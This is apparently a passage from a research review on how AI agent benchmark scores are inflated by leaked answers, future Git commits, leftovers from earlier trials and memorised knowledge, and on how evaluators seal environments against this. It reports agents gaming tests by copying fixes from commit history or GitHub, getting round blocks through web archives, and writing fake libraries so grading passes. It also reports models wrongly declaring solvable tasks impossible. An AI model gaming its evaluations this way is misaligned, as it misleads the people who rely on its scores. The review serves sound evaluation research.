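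The formula from the section on stored solutions gives a rough estimate of how much the leaks raised the overall score. The agent got about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added 0.24 × (0.95 − 0.85), or about 2.5 percentage points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. This figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.8%). The gap is weak evidence of inflation because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, and these detected answers added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect chance or easier questions among those with leakage.

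An agent can also find many leaked answers and score only slightly higher. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It already scored 97% without web search and scored 99% with it, so the leaks can't have added much.

### A repository that contains the fix

Software benchmarks leak answers for a different reason. SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, turn real bugs from public projects into tasks. The agent receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project from just before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. These projects use Git, a program that keeps every saved version, or commit. Resetting the files to an old version doesn't delete the later commits, one of which contains the fix.

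*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the AI developer Poolside discovered this problem. A model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly. In one of the logs, the agent searched the project's entire history for the name of a function in its task. It found a later commit that "fixes config type coercion", which was exactly what the task required, and printed the full change. The team fixed the benchmark by deleting all history outside the current branch from the task environments, and sent the correction to the benchmark's owners.

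SWE-bench had the same flaw. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that its maintainers have since removed future commits, but that older copies of the environments, including those at Jain's company, Cursor, still had them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that models can also exploit the flaw during training, earning rewards by looking up future commits.

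Deleting the history may not be enough. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied a missing function from the project's build folder, where an earlier installation had left a finished version. On another task, the model recovered the code from a second source folder.

Jain measured how often agents retrieve a fix and how much it helps them. Jain used a language model to classify the logs of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8, with the pass/fail results hidden. The model classified 57% of runs as finding the fix on the public web and 9% as finding it in the Git history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain then removed the Git history, blocked internet access except for software packages, and reran the tests. The table gives the success rates in percent. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

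| Benchmark | Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.80 | 74.40 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.33 | 76.06 |

Sealing the environment changes how models rank. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 leads the older Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open environment but trails it by 4.5 in the sealed one. Small drops such as GPT-5.5's could be due to chance, since identical runs of a coding agent can differ by several points. The drops on SWE-Bench Pro are harder to attribute to chance, though some of the loss may come from blocking legitimate documentation along with the fixes.

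An agent that copies a fix could often have written one itself. If Jain had counted every retrieved fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro (0.871 × 0.37), far below the 73% it achieved in the sealed environment. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

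Some of the other 114 might have failed on a second attempt anyway. But Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers would be much closer.

### Traces from earlier attempts

An agent's earlier attempts can also leave a solution in the environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the Git history from previous trials. The shared folder had unintentionally carried information between trials, and a researcher who checked only the agent's official memory would have missed this.

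Anthropic doesn't say how much this raised the scores. It advises starting every trial from a clean environment, which also keeps leftover files or a full disk from causing several trials to fail together. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) takes a similar precaution in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It builds a separate container, an isolated copy of the software environment, for each task and deletes the containers after every batch.

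### When finding the answer is the task

People use search agents because the answer is often already on the web, so a test that penalized every successful lookup would be useless. Dong, Ma and colleagues (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026) accept that on the live web, "lookup is part of the capability". They recommend restricting access when a test runs on its own closed websites, and recording the dates of tasks and answers when it runs on the real web.

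Han and colleagues' definition makes a workable distinction because it covers only pages derived from the test itself. An agent's skill at finding answer keys is of no use to someone with a new question, since no answer key exists. Finding a research paper that settles the question is useful to that person, even if the paper makes the question easy.

Finding the article a question was written from falls between these cases. The agent Valyu opened no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. This makes the score unreliable as a measure of medical reasoning, but a doctor asking the same question would want the agent to find that article.

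Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reproduce an image-rendering program, found a similar small program on its creator's website, and took inspiration from the code without copying it directly. They decline to call this cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is a normal engineering skill. Copying the exact fix from a future commit is more clearly cheating, because a programmer working on the unsolved bug could not have seen that commit.

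### What the remedies cost

Blocking a few websites is easy, but agents can still find answers elsewhere. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell only modestly, much less than when they turned search off. After Poolside blocked GitHub, its agents looked for solutions in web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. The block also interfered with legitimate work, since some tests download software from GitHub and programmers read library source code there. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that stronger models may find ways around its fixes.

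Cutting off the network is more reliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running that benchmark, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with no network access and no history after the original bug report. But this doesn't work for tasks that need the internet, such as one in Terminal-Bench that starts with a YouTube video. It also removes a tool that programmers use every day, so the score is a weaker measure of how the agent would perform at work.

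Closing the network can also lead agents to find new shortcuts. Dan and colleagues allowed agents to contact only the server running their model. Some agents that couldn't download a library wrote a fake one outside the project's files, and their work passed the original grading procedure. The researchers therefore copy only the agent's changes to those files into a clean container and grade them there. The solutions that relied on the fake libraries failed under this procedure. It doesn't catch a fake library inside the submitted changes, so the researchers audit for that separately.

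A frozen snapshot of the web would give every agent the same pages, and one taken before a benchmark's release couldn't contain copies of it. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who limited searches to pages from before each benchmark appeared. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search, so agents could find plenty of useful material that predated the tests. The drop from unrestricted search is an imprecise measure of contamination because the date filter could miss undated pages and also removed legitimate newer ones.

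A snapshot cannot test whether an agent can find current information, but it avoids some of the failures of the live web. Dong and colleagues examined 23 recorded failures from AssistantBench, which uses real websites, and attributed five to broken tasks rather than to the agent. In one of the five, the first search engine returned an error and the next required proof that the user was human.

New questions prevent contamination only until they spread. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which also turned out to have leaks. Gating the questions gives limited protection, because anyone with access can upload another copy. Many benchmarks also carry a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the questions out of training data,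 but Han and colleagues found copies from which someone had removed it. Private questions stay uncontaminated longer, and Jain prefers tests built from private code for this reason, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

Telling the agent not to look for existing solutions takes almost no effort. When Adams and colleagues added such an instruction, copying decreased but didn't stop. The instruction also rules out the possibility that the agent misunderstood the rules, which makes it fairer to penalise copying that an audit uncovers.

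Log audits do not change the agent's tools, so they suit tests in which search is part of the job. They can detect only what the logs record and the auditor knows to look for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could see Gemini Deep Research's final answer, a summary and the URLs it had visited, but not its searches or reasoning. They could therefore show that an answer was on a page the agent had opened, but not whether the agent had used it.

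## What remains when memory and privileged information are removed

After an experimenter empties an agent's memory, closes off hidden facts and seals the environment, the agent may still have the answer because its language model learned it in training. Wang, He and Lu wanted to measure their agent's "intrinsic reasoning", and they describe removing MP5's memory as "forcing all plans to be generated from the agent's core knowledge". But core knowledge is different from reasoning, since a model that has read the Minecraft wiki can recall the steps to a stone pickaxe. Without that knowledge, it couldn't deduce that mining stone requires a pickaxe, because this is just a rule of the game.

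MP5-core, a stripped-down agent, tried to mine stone with its bare hands, so its 10% success rate on hard tasks partly reflects missing facts. Such an agent's score can rise or fall with its pretrained knowledge, even if its reasoning stays the same.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more precisely, as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what earlier steps found. They distinguish it from memorisation, which is near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, and comprehension, which is answering correctly from learned associations. Naming the Minecraft tools in order needs only memorisation or comprehension, while deciding where to dig after two empty tunnels is closer to a search. A success rate doesn't show which of these abilities an agent used.

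### Asking the model what it knows

The simplest way to check what a model recalls is to quiz it. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) reports that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, named the right ingredients for 66% of Minecraft items. For the 37 items needed to make tools, which are more common, its accuracy was 81%. In 2024, *ADAM* tested several models on 754 recipe questions, and OpenAI's GPT models scored well above the others. Agents built on different models can therefore start with different amounts of game knowledge, even when their memories are equally empty.

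*FlashAdventure* (2025) applies the same idea to 34 browser adventure games. It tested two models with ten questions about particular scenes in five of the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered none correctly. GPT-4o was partly right on three and fully right on none. When asked what to do on a certain street, it correctly mentioned a boy standing there and a newspaper the player could get, but it suggested buying the paper in a shop instead of getting it from the boy.

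Ten questions are too few to rule out stored knowledge. If Claude could answer a quarter of all such questions, it would still miss ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). A quiz can also overstate or understate what a model remembers. GPT-4o may have guessed that a street has a newspaper boy, and a model that can't describe a scene from a question might still recognise it on the screen.

A model may also know a fact without using it. In one case, GPT-4o revealed knowledge of a game but didn't take the corresponding action when it played. With the same software around both models, GPT-4o completed 4.6% of the games' milestones and Claude completed 6.6%, although only GPT-4o had shown any familiarity with the games. Researchers have to change the game to find out how much a score depends on recall.

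### Changing the rules

*ADAM* describes such a test, in which the researchers altered Minecraft's crafting recipes to make a model's knowledge of them partly wrong. They compared Voyager with their own agent, also called ADAM, which learns recipes by experiment. ADAM records its inventory before and after an action, and the language model guesses which items the action required. The harness then removes those items one at a time and repeats the action. For example, if planks still appear without a crafting table, the table wasn't necessary.

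Both agents used GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the average number of steps to each level of tool or material, with successes out of three trials in brackets. Each trial had a limit of 200 steps.

| Goal | Voyager, normal recipes | Voyager, altered recipes | ADAM, normal recipes | ADAM, altered recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 (3) | 95 (2) | 23 (3) | 28 (3) |
| Stone tool | 10 (3) | 152 (2) | 33 (3) | 52 (3) |
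| Iron tool | 27 (3) | none | 53 (3) | 94 (3) |
| Diamond | 113 (2) | none | 68 (3) | 109 (2) |

With altered recipes, Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one. ADAM also slowed down, though much less, which suggests that the altered game is somewhat harder in itself. Much of Voyager's speed in the normal game evidently came from recipes the model already knew.

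However, the comparison probably exaggerates how much Voyager depends on the model's recall. The researchers kept the harness's messages about missing ingredients in the altered game, where those messages could be wrong, so false information from the harness may have caused some of Voyager's failures.

A second experiment in *ADAM* avoids this problem by changing only the language model in ADAM's harness. GPT-4-turbo helped identify the correct requirements in all 35 cases, whether the recipes were normal or altered. Llama-2-70B, which the researchers had trained on the recipe quiz, succeeded in 27 cases with normal recipes and 15 with altered ones. So models with the same score in the normal game can rely on recall to very different degrees, and a stronger model may not need it at all.

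Newer models still have trouble with altered rules in science. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated experiments that follow either a real scientific law or an altered version of it. The "historical" laws are classics that any model will have seen in training. The "recent" ones come from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. In one condition, the agent receives no observations and can rely only on prior knowledge and the task description. In another, it receives four observations and has to find the exact formula. The table gives average success rates for nine models in this second condition.

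| Laws | Real version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The models did best on the famous laws and worst on altered versions of them. Zhao, He and colleagues conclude that familiar laws keep models from using contrary evidence. That fits the smaller drop for recent laws, which the models could not have memorised. But the alterations also add nonlinear terms and interactions between variables, and four observations may be too few to identify such a formula, regardless of what the model has memorised. Letting models choose their own experiments helped only a little, with the best model succeeding on 1.7% of altered historical laws and 16.7% of altered recent ones.

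Failure under altered rules doesn't prove that success under the normal rules was only recall. An experienced typist is slow on a rearranged keyboard because habit gets in the way. Altered-rule tests likewise partly measure how well an agent can suppress what it knows, which may matter little to someone who wants the agent to play ordinary Minecraft.

Another way to reduce the value of recall is to write new games with their own rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that agents must discover by playing. Some rules defy common sense. In one game, hard work doesn't bring promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. Each agent plays a game five or ten times and can use what it learned in earlier rounds.

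Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 points on a normalised scale, while the best human players averaged 53.5. The humans had a higher peak score (84.3 compared with 80.1), but the researchers had selected them on that measure. Remembered solutions can't explain how well Opus did, because the games were new. Current agents can therefore work out some unfamiliar rules for themselves, though we can't tell how much they do this from their scores in a familiar game like Minecraft.

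### The case for scoring the whole system

Many developers would object that few people need to know how an agent performs without its memory and tools, since users get the whole system and care whether it works. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, agents had to mine iron, diamond or gold in a Minecraft world that earlier agents had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials without the earlier agents' memory and in 11 of 12 with it. The successful agents generally had a record of where the ore was. Such a record would invalidate a test of search, but the owner of a mining robot would want the robot to remember where it had found ore.

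Wang, Xie and colleagues modeled Voyager on human players, who "commit mastered skills to memory" and reuse them in similar situations. They were studying lifelong learning, not perception, so it made sense to keep the skill library and let Mineflayer handle the controls. An agent that started from nothing each time could not have shown lifelong learning.

The strongest argument against treating a stripped agent's score as its true ability is that even a stripped agent needs some harness, the software around the model, and the choice of harness affects the score. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Claude Opus 5's peak scores ranged from 50.7 to 74.5 depending on the harness. The best way of keeping experience also depended on the model. Among the six methods that Li, Qiu and colleagues compared, Kimi K3 did best with complete records of earlier rounds, while Opus 5 reached its highest scores with EvoTest,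 which rewrites the agent's prompt after each round. Both models did better still in OpenCode, a general coding harness that let them decide when to review their notes.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, comes close to this position. It treats testing, repair and stored skills as parts of one system. It reports that in the robot-programming system ASPIRE, a skill library and an engine for rerunning and repairing programs together raised success on simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. The success rate of the model alone would be a poor guide to the performance of a robot that runs the complete system.

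These are good reasons to publish system scores, as long as they are labelled as such, but they don't justify treating those scores as a measure of the model's reasoning. Stored solutions and privileged information can make an agent more useful without making its model better at reasoning.

A system score should also include the cost of the experience behind it. If building a memory costs B and agents use it for N later tasks that cost c each, the average cost per task is

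c + B/N.

A memory shared by many agents can require few resources per agent even if B is large, but one used for a single test may require more than solving the task from scratch. The 11 successes in 12 trials depended on earlier exploration, so a fair account of the resources used should include it. Li, Luo and colleagues list cost among five quantities that reports in their field rarely state.

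Wang, He and Lu report clearly how much of a human expert's time is used. When MP5-core showed the expert a log, hard tasks took 310 seconds of the expert's time. The best version took 79 seconds, out of a total of about 21 minutes. The success rates don't show this saving. Unlike B, human help takes time on every task, so running more tasks doesn't lower the average.

### When removal hides ability

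An experimenter can also remove too much. An agent with a good plan will fail if it can't see or act well enough to carry it out, and its score will understate its planning ability.

When *ADAM* tested Voyager without game metadata, the agent received only its inventory and messages from its actions. It had found a river in two of three trials with the metadata, but found none without it. It had no way to detect water, so even good planning couldn't have helped. The ADAM agent also failed all three trials when the researchers removed the model that described its camera images.

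Poor visual perception can have the same effect as none. *VistaWise* reports that language models couldn't manage complex Minecraft tasks when they had to read the screen themselves. With a separate object detector, the agent made no crafting errors, so the problem was perception. Weak controllers cause similar failures. The agents in MC-EvoBench never managed to make sticks, regardless of the knowledge available to their planners.

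Even a sensible limit on an agent's memory can be too tight. When Yi and colleagues cut how long an agent remembers a block it can no longer see from 20 seconds to four, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash lost 13.6 points (interval 5.0 to 21.0). A human player remembers a cave wall for longer than four seconds, so the shorter limit would make the test of search less fair.

Removal can also make different agents look alike. Without hidden facts, the three mid-sized models in that study scored nearly the same on Survival but very differently on Discovery. Almost all of the Discovery gap came from items made of surface materials, and making a wide variety of those adds little to the Survival score.

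Researchers can find the cause of a failure by giving back one missing piece at a time. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that keeps a memory of earlier work. Its researchers ran tasks with the memory on, with it off, and with only the decisive facts supplied. In every task, the agent given only those facts passed the checks that it had passed with memory and failed without it. They concluded that the agent without memory lacked knowledge, not reasoning ability. The result supports their diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that the memory is useful in general, because they had derived the answer key from the same memory.

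*FlashAdventure* restored the plan by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from complete walkthroughs. In a Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints and every milestone in 758 turns with them, so planning seems to have been the main obstacle there. In a room-escape game, it missed the first milestone even with hints because it couldn't match the visual patterns that the puzzle required, so a better plan would have made no difference.

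### Matching the conditions to the question

The right amount to remove depends on which ability the experimenter wants to measure.

| Question | What to leave in | What to remove or control |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent plan? | Exact perception, reliable tools, the facts it needs | Stored plans and familiar solutions |
| Can it search? | Exact perception, reliable tools, recipes, equipment | Hidden positions and maps from earlier runs |
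| Can it learn? | A memory that starts empty, and enough practice | Familiar rules and leftover changes to the world |
| Is it useful in practice? | Everything the user will have | Answers that real users wouldn't have |

To test planning, *Plancraft* (2024) removes the Minecraft world. The agent only has to turn one set of items into another, using an inventory and a crafting grid. This still doesn't isolate planning completely. Llama 70B succeeded on 91% of smelting tasks but only 12% of recipes that require a particular grid arrangement, so part of its difficulty may have been placing items in the right slots. When models could declare a task impossible, they often did so for tasks they could have solved.

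Yi and colleagues chose conditions that suit a test of search. Their written advice about ore depths makes an agent less likely to fail for lack of a fact it could have looked up. The same advice would spoil a test of whether the model knows or can work out where to dig.

A test of learning has to keep the memory. Song and colleagues describe an agent as A = (π, z, U), where π chooses actions, z is what the agent retains, and U updates z from experience. Removing the memory leaves only π, which can't improve between runs. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points between its early and late rounds when it forgot each round, and 16.9 when it kept the records. The condition without memory is still needed as a control, but the difference between the two gains measures learning.

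To measure practical usefulness, the experimenter should test the agent as people will use it, on new tasks like theirs, and report the resources its experience and human help required. For instance, a home robot should keep its map of the home, but a coding agent shouldn't have access to a fix that wouldn't exist yet in real use.

One task can involve several of these abilities, so the final score may not show which one failed. In Haunted Inn, one of the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, the player assigns guests to rooms and has to discover which rooms are safe for which guests. One agent learned the rule correctly but then filled the rooms without thinking ahead, which left no safe room for a later guest.
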